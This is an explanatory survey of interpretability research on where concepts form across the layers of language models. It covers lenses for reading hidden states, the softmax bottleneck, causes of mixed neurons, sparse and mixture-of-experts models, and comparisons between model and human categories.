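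A sentence and its translation share a meaning but few tokens, so comparing them is a direct way to look for meaning separate from wording. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares activations for translated pairs of sentences with those for unrelated pairs. Activations were more alike for the translated pairs, and the difference between the two kinds of pairs was greatest in the middle layers.

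On a common account, a multilingual model converts the input language into shared concepts, works with those concepts, and then converts them into the output language. Similar activations across languages don't by themselves show that the model uses shared concepts. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) cites stronger evidence from Dumas and colleagues, who transferred a concept's activations between prompts in different languages and observed the effect on the output.

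The shared concepts could be English ones, since English dominates most training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training a version of GPT-2 on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The model's features still responded to the most even mixture of languages in the middle layers, 5 and 6, which shows that English need not be the common language. The paper also calls this pattern a fundamental property of the architecture, but an experiment on one architecture can't establish that.

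Some findings do not fit the three-stage account. The same researchers found that the mechanisms for words such as "the" stayed mostly specific to one language, and that some alignment between languages was already present at layer 0. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, features shared between languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while features specific to one language appeared mostly in the middle to late layers.

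It makes sense for language-specific features to return near the output. After a model has determined the content of a French continuation, it still has to produce French words, so it can't safely discard the information that the text is in French.

### Comparison with brain recordings

Some researchers compare layers with brain activity instead of with named concepts. Usually they give the same text to people in a scanner and to a language model. They fit a linear map from one layer's activations to the brain recordings and measure how well its predictions correlate with the recordings. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI and concluded that the studies support the view that intermediate layers predict brain activity better than other layers.

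Longer activation vectors give the linear map more numbers to work with, which can inflate the match. Lin and colleagues controlled for this and found that larger models no longer matched the brain better, according to López-Cardona and colleagues. This is less of a problem when comparing layers within one transformer, because the residual stream has the same width at every depth. But a layer whose activations vary in more directions could still give the map an advantage, and Cheng and colleagues found such layers in the middle of the network.

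The best layer also depends on which aspect of reading researchers try to match. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) reports that information about individual words matched EEG recordings best at layers 1 and 2 of 32, and that the match then declined almost steadily with depth. It reports that deep layers instead revealed the context of the passage.

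### Turning a hidden state into token scores

If h is the final hidden vector of a language model and w_v is the direction for token v, the token's score is w_v·h. Its probability is

P(v) = exp(w_v·h) / Σᵤ exp(wᵤ·h)

The vocabulary usually has far more tokens than h has dimensions, so the scores can't vary independently. This restriction is called the softmax bottleneck.

For example, suppose a model has one dimension and three tokens, A, B and C, whose directions are 1, 0 and −1. Their scores are then h, 0 and −h. A scores highest when h is positive and C scores highest when h is negative, but no value of h puts both A and C above B. The model therefore can't express a prediction that the next token is A half the time and C the other half.

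The restriction matters much less for picking a single token. In two dimensions, 50,000 token vectors can be spaced evenly around a circle, and a vector that points along any one of them gives that token the highest score. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any desired accuracy. But on this circle, giving a token 99% probability would require a vector hundreds of millions of times as long as the token vectors, so this solution may be impractical to learn.

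During training, the final map also compresses the error signals passing back through it, an observation that *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) credits to Godey and Artzi. Each token has an error, its predicted probability minus the correct one, and the hidden vector receives only the sum of the token directions weighted by these errors. In the example with three tokens, suppose the probabilities of A and C are each 0.2 too low and that of B is 0.4 too high. The sum is −0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × (−1) = 0, so the layers below get no signal to change even though the prediction is wrong.

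The final map can preserve all the information about concepts in h. It outputs more numbers than it takes in, so if the token directions span the whole space, anyone who knows them can work out h exactly from the scores. Information is lost when the model picks a token, because one choice from 50,000 conveys at most 15.6 bits. Any loss or rearrangement of concepts inside the model must happen in the layers before the final map.

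### Reading tokens from earlier layers

The residual stream has the same width throughout, so researchers can apply the final map to an earlier layer and skip the remaining layers. This method, called the logit lens (a logit is a token's score), produces a ranked list of tokens at every depth without any further training.

The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every depth. Suppose the final map reads "cat" along (1, 0), but a middle layer stores it along (0, 1) and a later layer rotates it into place. The logit lens then gives "cat" a score of zero in the middle layer, even though the feature is fully present. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports a real case in which the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 on a prompt for GPT-Neo-2.7B.

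The tuned lens corrects for such changes by learning a separate linear map for each layer, fitted so that its predictions match the model's final output. It gave sensible predictions where the logit lens failed. But because the maps are fitted to the final output, the tuned lens can skip intermediate steps. If a model has to work out nine before it can reach the answer, seven, the tuned lens may show seven as soon as the answer is predictable.

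Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, whose experiment on swapping small parts of concept vectors appeared above, developed an alternative in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in its activations would change the final hidden vectors at the same position and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave a matrix J. Their Jacobian lens reads the tokens from

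W·norm(J h(ℓ))

where W contains the token directions and norm is the model's usual rescaling. If J leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", readings from the early layers included "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers gave "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, the readings switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

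Gurnee and colleagues found the same sequence more generally. Readings from the first third of the model were mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, the readings were often names of abstract topics that persisted from one token to the next. After that, they increasingly matched the next token.

These boundaries could be artefacts of the lens, so the researchers ran a test that did not use it. They blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …" and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activations shifted gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to the activations for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports the first boundary but not the second.

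The Jacobian lens still gives only a partial view, because it finds concepts that correspond to single tokens and that the model could put into words. These account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, an outside researcher calls the main evidence compelling and expects the lens to be useful but limited.

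*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) used a different method and found a weaker shift near the output. A language model labelled over 93% of the concepts found in each of two models as concerning only the input. It labelled the rest as concerning both input and output, and these became more common in later layers. It labelled none as concerning only the output. The last layers may therefore add information about the next token without removing everything else.

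### How researchers choose a layer

Researchers give several reasons for working in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues concentrate on the layers where their lens produces abstract content, between the noisy early layers and the late ones that mostly predict tokens. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that the early and late layers of multilingual BERT were more specific to one language, and used a middle layer to predict brain activity across languages.

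Some reasons for choosing a layer have nothing to do with concepts. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) gives three reasons for using layer 10 of Evo, a model trained on DNA. Earlier studies had favoured middle layers for new tasks, the activations in layers 9 and 10 were the most evenly spread, and layer 10 was the deepest at which the calculation stayed stable in a 16-bit number format.

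Other teams try many layers and keep the one that works best. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual way of choosing where to place a probe or add a steering vector. Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and token positions for the direction that best controlled whether a model refused requests. Such a search is sensible if the aim is to control the model, but it selects the depth where a concept is clearest, so the result doesn't represent the model as a whole.

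The choice of layer therefore affects which concepts researchers report. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their emotion vectors from about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, within the band where Gurnee and colleagues found abstract content. The same search would probably have found more content about individual words in the first layers, and more about the next token in the last layers. Finding many abstract concepts in one middle layer doesn't show how common they are across the model.

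There is also a risk of circularity, because if earlier studies lead researchers to examine only middle layers, most of the evidence will come from those layers. Choosing a layer in advance can also miss a peak elsewhere. In the study of silent reading, the gain in matching words was 14.0 percentage points at layer 20, which an earlier report had used, and 16.8 at the best layer.

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how results change across layers as well as the best score. The range of layers searched also matters. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the correctness of an answer was easiest to read about 65 to 70% of the way through five models. But the search began at 60% and selected that depth in one model, so an earlier layer might have done better.

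## Does packing explain where concepts are found, or only why neurons are mixed?

The compression argument uses packing to explain both why neurons are mixed and why concepts are found in hidden layers. These are separate claims, and the evidence for the first is much better.

Even mixed neurons could have causes other than packing. Scherlis and colleagues acknowledge this in their work on limited capacity. Shi and colleagues say nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

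### When a neuron's axis matters

Features at right angles look mixed if their directions don't line up with the neurons. In the earlier two-neuron example, rotating the red and blue directions by 45 degrees made both neurons respond to both colours without losing any information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that this can happen in a layer with exactly as many neurons as features, where a shortage of neurons can't be the cause.

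A ReLU changes the situation because it acts on each neuron separately. The table shows what it does to the rotated code, with red at (0.71, 0.71) and blue at (−0.71, 0.71):

| Input | Neurons before the ReLU | Neurons after the ReLU | Red and blue readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 |
| Blue | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | 1 and 1 |

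Blue now has the same activations as a purple made from half-strength red and half-strength blue, so no later layer can distinguish them. The ReLU leaves the original code unchanged because the amount of a colour is never negative. Lining up features with neurons therefore helps a layer with a ReLU avoid this loss of information. The residual stream has no such function, so the alignment doesn't have this benefit there.

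The reason also disappears if the network can keep its neurons positive, because the ReLU doesn't change positive values. Adding 1 to both neurons does this for every input in the table, and a later layer can subtract the 1. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they put a ReLU in the hidden layer of their copying network and gave the layer biases. Training made all the biases positive, and the neurons behaved linearly.

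Computing an absolute value requires the ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When Elhage and colleagues trained 40 hidden neurons to do this for 100 inputs, the features aligned with individual neurons. Each neuron responded to a single input when the inputs were often nonzero, but inputs shared neurons when they were rarely nonzero. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one large weight and several small ones. Such a neuron seems to respond to one feature on the examples that activate it most, but to a mix of features on the rest, as do many neurons in language models.

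### Mixing by chance

A penalty on the sum of absolute activations also favours the neuron axes. The sum is 1 for (1, 0) but about 1.4 for (0.71, 0.71), so the penalty is lowest when a feature uses a single neuron. However, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows with a small copying network that the same penalty can leave two features on one neuron while other neurons are free.

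Their network has at least as many neurons as features. If we ignore interference and a constant factor, a feature's weight on a neuron grows during training when its size is above

λ/(1 − |w|²)

and shrinks when it is below, where w is the feature's direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. Large weights pull ahead and small ones vanish, so the neuron with the largest random starting weight for a feature usually ends up representing it.

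Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/d, where d is the number of neurons. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, as they are half the time, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features can stay. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

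n²/4d

For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks followed this trend.

The result depends on training data in which only one feature is active at a time. If two features with opposite weights on a neuron occurred together, they would cancel out, and training would tend to separate them. Chance therefore better explains a neuron that responds to two things that almost never occur together. This isn't a severe restriction, because many unrelated properties almost never do.

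These accidental pairs meet Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, because the directions overlap and a ReLU can read both features. But the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions, so lack of room can't have produced them.

### Redundancy and repeated words

Neurons can also be mixed because a network needs backups. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, analyse dropout that switches off a fraction D of the neurons in each layer. If a code without backups can carry an amount of information C, only about C(1 − D)ᴺ of it survives N layers. With error correction, about C(1 − D) can survive. For ten layers and 20% dropout, that is 11% of C without backups and 80% with error correction.

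Backups can mix neurons even when there are more neurons than features. Suppose two features have strengths a and b, and three neurons store a, b and a + b. If any one neuron fails, the other two still determine both features. The neuron that stores a + b responds to both features. Giving each feature its own neuron and its own backup would take four neurons.

Some apparent mixing may come from how researchers count concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may share a word. A neuron that is active on "bank" in texts about both rivers and money might be detecting the word itself. Counting the two senses as two concepts would then make the neuron look more mixed than it is.

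### Telling the causes apart

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Cause of mixing | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| Packing | The layer holds more readable features than it has neurons. Mixing increases as features become rarer. |
| Rotation | One rotation gives every feature its own axis. Features don't interfere, even when they occur together. |
| Chance | New starting weights mix different features. Some mixing remains when neurons outnumber features. |
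| Redundancy | More noise during training increases mixing. Features remain readable when some neurons fail. |
| Repeated words | The neuron responds to one word in several senses, but not to its synonyms. |

The one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied seems to have far more features than neurons, which is evidence for packing over rotation. Its neuron that responds to several languages is weaker evidence, because features that rarely occur together could also share a neuron by chance.

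Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kong and colleagues changed the amount of mixing directly, by splitting neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logic tasks this reduced mixing and raised accuracy, most of all where neurons had been most crowded. The gain suggests that mixing had been lowering accuracy, as one would expect if the network had too few neurons. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, which suggests that the extra neurons mattered more than which features each one received.

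Packing is therefore the best-supported explanation for mixed neurons in layers with an activation function, though chance and redundancy probably contribute too. In the residual stream, rotation alone is enough to explain the mixing.

### What packing adds to hidden layers

Packing may well explain why hidden layers can represent so many concepts. In a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a hidden layer without packing could hold at most 4,096 independent features, while the output has a separate score for each token. We would then expect to find more features in the output than in any hidden layer. With packing, about 3,200 dimensions can be enough for a million features if only 50 random ones are active at a time. Without it, a model that represents thousands of people, places and subjects, along with grammar and tone, would quickly run out of dimensions.

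Packing can give a layer room for a million features, but it doesn't determine what those features will be. A layer could use the room for spellings and punctuation as easily as for sadness or the French language. Hidden layers can also contain concepts without packing. Hinton's family-tree network represented nationality and generation with a handful of units, and the Othello network had 512 dimensions, more than it needed for 192 board directions.

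### The residual stream has a constant width

Lack of room is even less able to explain why concepts are easier to find at some depths than at others. Researchers usually find abstract content more easily before the last layers of a language model, but the residual stream has the same width at every depth, so limited width alone can't explain a peak in the middle.

Packing could still help explain where concepts are found if layers of equal width differ in how many features they have to represent or how much redundancy they need. Marshall and Kirchner found some variation of this kind in an image network, whose codes were less redundant in the intermediate layers than in the early and late ones. That would leave the intermediate layers with more room for different features. But something other than width would then have to explain why the demand for features or redundancy changes with depth.

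The available estimates of crowding don't peak in the middle layers either. In Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features was highest at the second MLP step and fell in the middle layers. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises similar evidence from Gurnee and colleagues. They found that early layers tend to pack in many features, while middle layers include neurons dedicated to high-level features.

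One of those middle-layer neurons responds to French text. Shi and colleagues report that removing such a neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model hardly depended on any single neuron for French.

So at least in these models, concepts are easiest to see in single neurons where packing seems weaker. The theory of packing should lead us to expect this, because packing lets a layer hold more concepts but makes them harder to see by inspecting one neuron at a time.

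The final hidden vector also poses a problem for the idea that packing determines where concepts are found. It is packed, since token directions overlap there too, but its content is largely different, as readings shift from abstract topics towards the next token.

### Intermediate steps and fixed outputs

The order of computation gives a more direct reason for concepts to appear where they do. Suppose a model needs at least a layers to compute a concept from the input tokens, and at least b more to turn it into a prediction. In a model with L layers, the concept must then be present somewhere between layer a and layer L − b to be useful. Identifying a single word takes few layers, while identifying the topic of a paragraph probably takes more, because the model has to combine information from many positions. Both a and b depend on the task, not on how tightly concepts are packed into the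 layers.

This explains when concepts appear but not why they should fade. The residual stream carries information forward until something removes it, so a concept could remain there long after the model has used it. In the middle of the network, later positions in the text can still read the vector through attention, so a concept that doesn't help predict the next token may help predict a later one. After the last layer, only the map to token scores reads the vector, so there is reason to remove concepts that don't help predict the next token by that point.

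Suppose a leftover concept adds a vector c to the final hidden vector. The score of each token v then changes by

w_v·c

where w_v is the token's direction. If the change is the same for every token, the probabilities stay the same. Otherwise the leftover concept alters the prediction. Training therefore has a reason to remove c, or to turn it into something that improves the prediction of the next token.

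This also fits the contrast with image classifiers, where the concepts that researchers probed for were the outputs themselves.

If these accounts are right, networks that pack less should still form concepts, at depths that match the steps of their computations. Researchers can make networks pack less in several ways, though most have drawbacks. Elhage and colleagues removed packing from their toy networks by penalising activity in the hidden layer, but this raised the error because the networks dropped the less important features. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can also stay mixed in a network without packing.

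### Networks with mostly zero weights

Limiting the connections between neurons has worked better. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept about three-quarters of the activations at zero.

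Limiting a network to few connections gives even the residual stream preferred axes, because rotating the stream would turn many of the zero weights into nonzero ones. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few of the stream's coordinates, so the network is less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

The researchers tested 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss low. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Removing only those parts badly damaged performance on the task, so the network needed them.

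In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer has a neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
2. In layer 10, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

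In another task, the model must close a simple list with one bracket or a nested list with two. In layer 2, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. In layer 4, it applies a threshold to this measure to determine whether two closing brackets are needed.

This explanation also predicted that the model would start to mistake nested lists for simple ones as the lists got longer, because the model takes an average and a long list dilutes the signal. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

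Which kind of quote opened a string and how deeply a list is nested are facts that the model has to compute from the input tokens before it can choose an output token. It computes them in hidden layers even when its neurons have fairly clean meanings. These facts appear in early layers because they take only a step or two to compute. In a task that requires tracking a variable's type, the model needs two attention steps. The first links the variable's name to the place where the program created it, and the second copies the type to where the model needs it.

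The sparse networks reduce mixing but don't remove it. Some parts that had one clear meaning within a task had other meanings elsewhere in the training data. The researchers also chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives broader support, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

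Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Widening a network without changing the number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret, which suggests that the extra width let it separate concepts it would otherwise have mixed. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable models.

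### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts is a more practical design, and many large language models already use it. It replaces each MLP step with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for the experts it doesn't choose.

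Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would pack features together less. An ordinary network computes every neuron for every token, so a neuron that is useful only for German wastes computation on French text. Sharing the neuron with other features reduces this waste. A mixture of experts also reduces it by skipping the German neurons when the text is French, so it gains less from sharing.

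Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction, but *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) reports one on toy networks. It compares an ordinary copying network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, to mixtures that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network stored the most features per dimension. The mixtures stored fewer as the number of experts grew, tending towards one per dimension. The ordinary network's error was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap became small with many experts.

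Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code, and trained probes that used between 1 and 64 neurons. If a probe with one neuron does as well as a probe with many, that neuron is mostly dedicated to the concept. Single-neuron probes were often nearly perfect in the experts but did much worse in ordinary models.

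Models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, had noticeably more mixing than a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%. Total size doesn't seem to explain why mixture-of-experts models had cleaner neurons than ordinary models. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion per token, had cleaner neurons than OLMo-7B, an ordinary model of about the same total size.

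The comparison favours the mixtures in two ways. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer and any expert, so a mixture had many more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. Separately, a probe on single neurons measures whether concepts line up with them, not whether a layer holds more features than dimensions.

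Concepts still form inside these models, and many are quite specific. One expert, for example, specialises in closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. But all the experts read from and write to the same residual stream, which can be as packed as before. So cleaner neurons in the experts do little to explain why abstract concepts are easiest to read from the stream at particular depths.

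### Concepts placed just before the output

Designers can also choose where a network represents concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built this way. Its concept layer is between the last transformer layer and the map to token scores.

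To get labels, the researchers first built a system that drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model learned to predict both these concepts and the text. Since no list can cover everything, models of this kind also have a part for information that the named concepts leave out.

Leaving out some details, we can write the final hidden vector as

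h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + u

where cⱼ is the strength of concept j, eⱼ is its direction and u is the unnamed remainder. The score of token v is then

w_v·h = c₁(w_v·e₁) + c₂(w_v·e₂) + … + w_v·u

so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. To strengthen or suppress a concept, a user changes its cⱼ.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately.

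Concepts can therefore sit right before the output if training puts them there. The last hidden vector of an ordinary language model holds fewer readable concepts because its training doesn't require them, not because they wouldn't fit. But Steerling-8B doesn't show where concepts would form without labels. Its transformer layers must also compute which concepts are present before the concept layer can use them, so related information must exist in earlier layers.

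Packing probably plays a part in this design too, because models of this size usually have a few thousand dimensions, too few for 33,000 concept directions to all be at right angles to each other. The overlap lets one vector carry all the concepts, but the designers chose which concepts to include and where to put them.

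## Why should people recognise the features a network keeps?

The designers of Steerling-8B gave it concepts that people had already named. Nobody does this for an ordinary network. The argument from discarding implies only that such a network will keep regularities that help with its task. Yet many of the features researchers report have everyday names, such as "lamp", "sadness" and "French".

People recognise these features partly because people and networks deal with the same world. Feathers, beaks and eggs occur together regardless of who observes them, so any learner that has to predict one from another benefits from grouping birds. Language models also learn from text that people wrote. English has the word "sad" because its speakers find the distinction useful, and a model that predicts their next word has to track when they would make that distinction. People and networks also do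 some of the same tasks, and lamps help both tell a bedroom from a kitchen.

There is some evidence that the features networks keep match human concepts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study in which speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story. Their brain activity fitted one common conceptual space, and models of the three languages learned the same space. The paper also cites a finding that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in more similar ways. This is weaker evidence, because models could resemble each other in ways that people don't share.

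The argument is incomplete because a regularity can help with a network's task without mattering to people, or matter to people without helping with the task. Hinton's family-tree network apparently did not encode a person's sex, which most people would notice first. The Othello network stored discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Language models also have to predict spelling and grammar. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes 200 clusters of the input vectors that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, has for its 50,265 tokens, and discounts 74 of them as uninteresting. Many of the others group tokens by meaning, but many group them by capital letters, parts of speech or endings such as "-ing". People can name those properties, but the argument doesn't rule out a property that helps predict text and that nobody has ever noticed. Published features would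 rarely include one, because researchers mostly report what they can describe. Even a high automatic score for a description doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

### Human and model categories

A direct test is to compare a model's groupings with those people make. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, did this with data from three classic psychology studies. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, and later Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, asked people how well items fitted a category. An orange, for instance, is a typical fruit, and a squash is a poor example of one. The combined data cover 1,049 items. The paper reports 34 categories, although the figures for the three studies add up to 36.

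The researchers examined more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were next-token models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and some were encoders such as BERT. They also included word embeddings from two older methods, Word2Vec and GloVe. For each item, they took the input vector, before the model had used any context, and the hidden-layer vectors for a sentence such as "This is a robin."

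They then sorted the vectors with k-means, a method that divides items into a chosen number of clusters and keeps each item close to the average of its cluster. They used as many clusters as there were human categories and measured how well the two groupings agreed, on a scale where chance scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Every model scored above chance, with scores of about 0.55 at the best layer. A version of BERT with 340 million parameters reached 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times its size.

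The scores at the input are less certain. The paper's text gives an average of about 0.45, but no model in its detailed table scores above 0.29, and Llama 3.1 70B scores below 0.04 on all three datasets.

The models matched people much less closely on which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector is to its category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the order of these similarities with the order of the human ratings, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order. At the input, BERT scored between 0.25 and 0.38 and Word2Vec between 0.35 and 0.44, while most next-token models scored below 0.2. The hidden layers that best recovered the categories usually scored even lower.

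These low scores show that overall similarity doesn't follow typicality, but the models could still hold the information along a direction that contributes little to the similarity between two words. Typicality is also hard to detect in the input layer because Llama splits the average item into 2.2 tokens, so the input vector for many a word is an average of the vectors for its fragments. However, Shani and colleagues report that the number of tokens didn't correlate with their results.

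The broad categories form early in training. Across 57 snapshots of OLMo-7B, agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. Over the rest of training, the best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23.

### Do models compress harder than people?

Shani and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from a measure that combines compression with the loss of meaning. For N items in clusters of size N_c, it is

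L = I(X;C) + βD

I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ_c N_c log₂ N_c

D = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē_c|²

where the inner sum in D runs over the items in cluster c, eᵢ is an item's vector and ē_c is the average vector of its cluster. The first term is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. For eight items, one big cluster costs 0 bits, two clusters of four cost 1 bit, and eight clusters of one cost 3 bits. D, the distortion, is the spread within clusters. It falls as clusters get smaller and tighter, so the two terms pull against each other. The researchers set β to 1.

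The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and allow flexible reasoning.

The comparison favours the models by design. The human data contain ratings but no vectors, so the distortion of human categories also has to be measured in an embedding space, and k-means is designed to make this distortion small. Suppose a model places six animals along a line, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, flying fish at 2, penguin at 5, salmon at 6 and trout at 7. The two tightest clusters are the first three animals and the last three, with a distortion of 0.67. Grouping the animals into birds and fish also gives two sets of three, so the first term is still 1 bit, but the distortion rises to 4.67. The human categories therefore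 score 5.67 and the clusters 1.67. The difference arises because the model puts the penguin near the salmon, so the score doesn't measure how compactly a person stores "bird".

So the result is mostly a second sign that models and people arrange items differently. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as a proxy and "one lens among many". They also found no significant relation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though they compared only 13 models.

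Shani and colleagues' formula also omits what the categories are for. The usual information bottleneck represents this with a second variable, and *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists studies that apply the bottleneck to categories such as colour terms and tenses. Shani and colleagues had no such variable for their items, so they used closeness between vectors instead.

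There seems to be no direct replication yet, but research on colour names has a natural second variable and reaches a different verdict on people. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, scored languages by

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where M is the colour a speaker has in mind, W is the word and U is the actual colour. A language does well if its colour words are few and simple but still let a listener work out the colour. Languages around the world came close to the best possible trade-off. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends this analysis to household containers and animals, which are closer to the items in the psychology studies.

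Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, applied the colour measure to 39 language models. They showed each model 330 colours, as numbers or as images, and had it choose among English colour terms. Larger models trained to follow instructions generally came closer to English and to the optimum. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came closest, but some very large models did poorly. Two models divided the colours more like languages with few speakers than like English, so a model can have recognisably human categories that aren't those of its main training language.

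To reduce the role of memorised English, the researchers then invented words and assigned them to colours at random. A model saw some examples and named all the colours, and its answers supplied the examples for the next round. Over many rounds, the random systems became more efficient and more like human ones. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of systems that people develop in the same experiment. The other models settled on simple systems with few distinctions. This result fits the claim that models compress more than people do, and it fits that claim better than the comparison of L does.

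### The strong feature hypothesis

Birds and colours are concepts people already had, but the strong feature hypothesis also covers everything else in the network. It claims that everything a network uses is a direction, which is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both claims are true, a large enough catalogue of features would explain the whole model, and a safety researcher could search it for dangerous features.

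Critics object that a feature can be a real part of a computation and still mean nothing on its own. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter affects the result but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a list of the inputs that gave it a high value could look arbitrary. A person has to know what the program does with the counter to understand it.

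Features near the output can have a similar problem. Suppose only the final map reads a direction d. If the feature has strength z and everything else stays the same, the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens u and v is

P(u)/P(v) = K exp(z(w_u − w_v)·d)

where K is a constant. As z grows, this ratio can only rise, only fall or stay constant. Now suppose that writers call the weather "extreme" on very cold and very hot days, and "mild" in between. A single temperature feature can't produce that pattern, so the model needs at least two, perhaps one that grows with cold and one that grows with heat. A more complicated pattern would take more pieces, and a piece that only adjusts the odds between 12 and 15 degrees may have no better description than that.

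Some knowledge may have no feature. A chess program can choose a move because it searched many later positions and the move scored best. The program contains the rules for searching and a final score, but it may contain nothing that represents the reason the move is good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge "tacit". Even a clear feature can leave unexplained how the network recognises a concept. For example, finding an Arabic feature doesn't tell us whether the network recognises Arabic by its alphabet or by its grammar.

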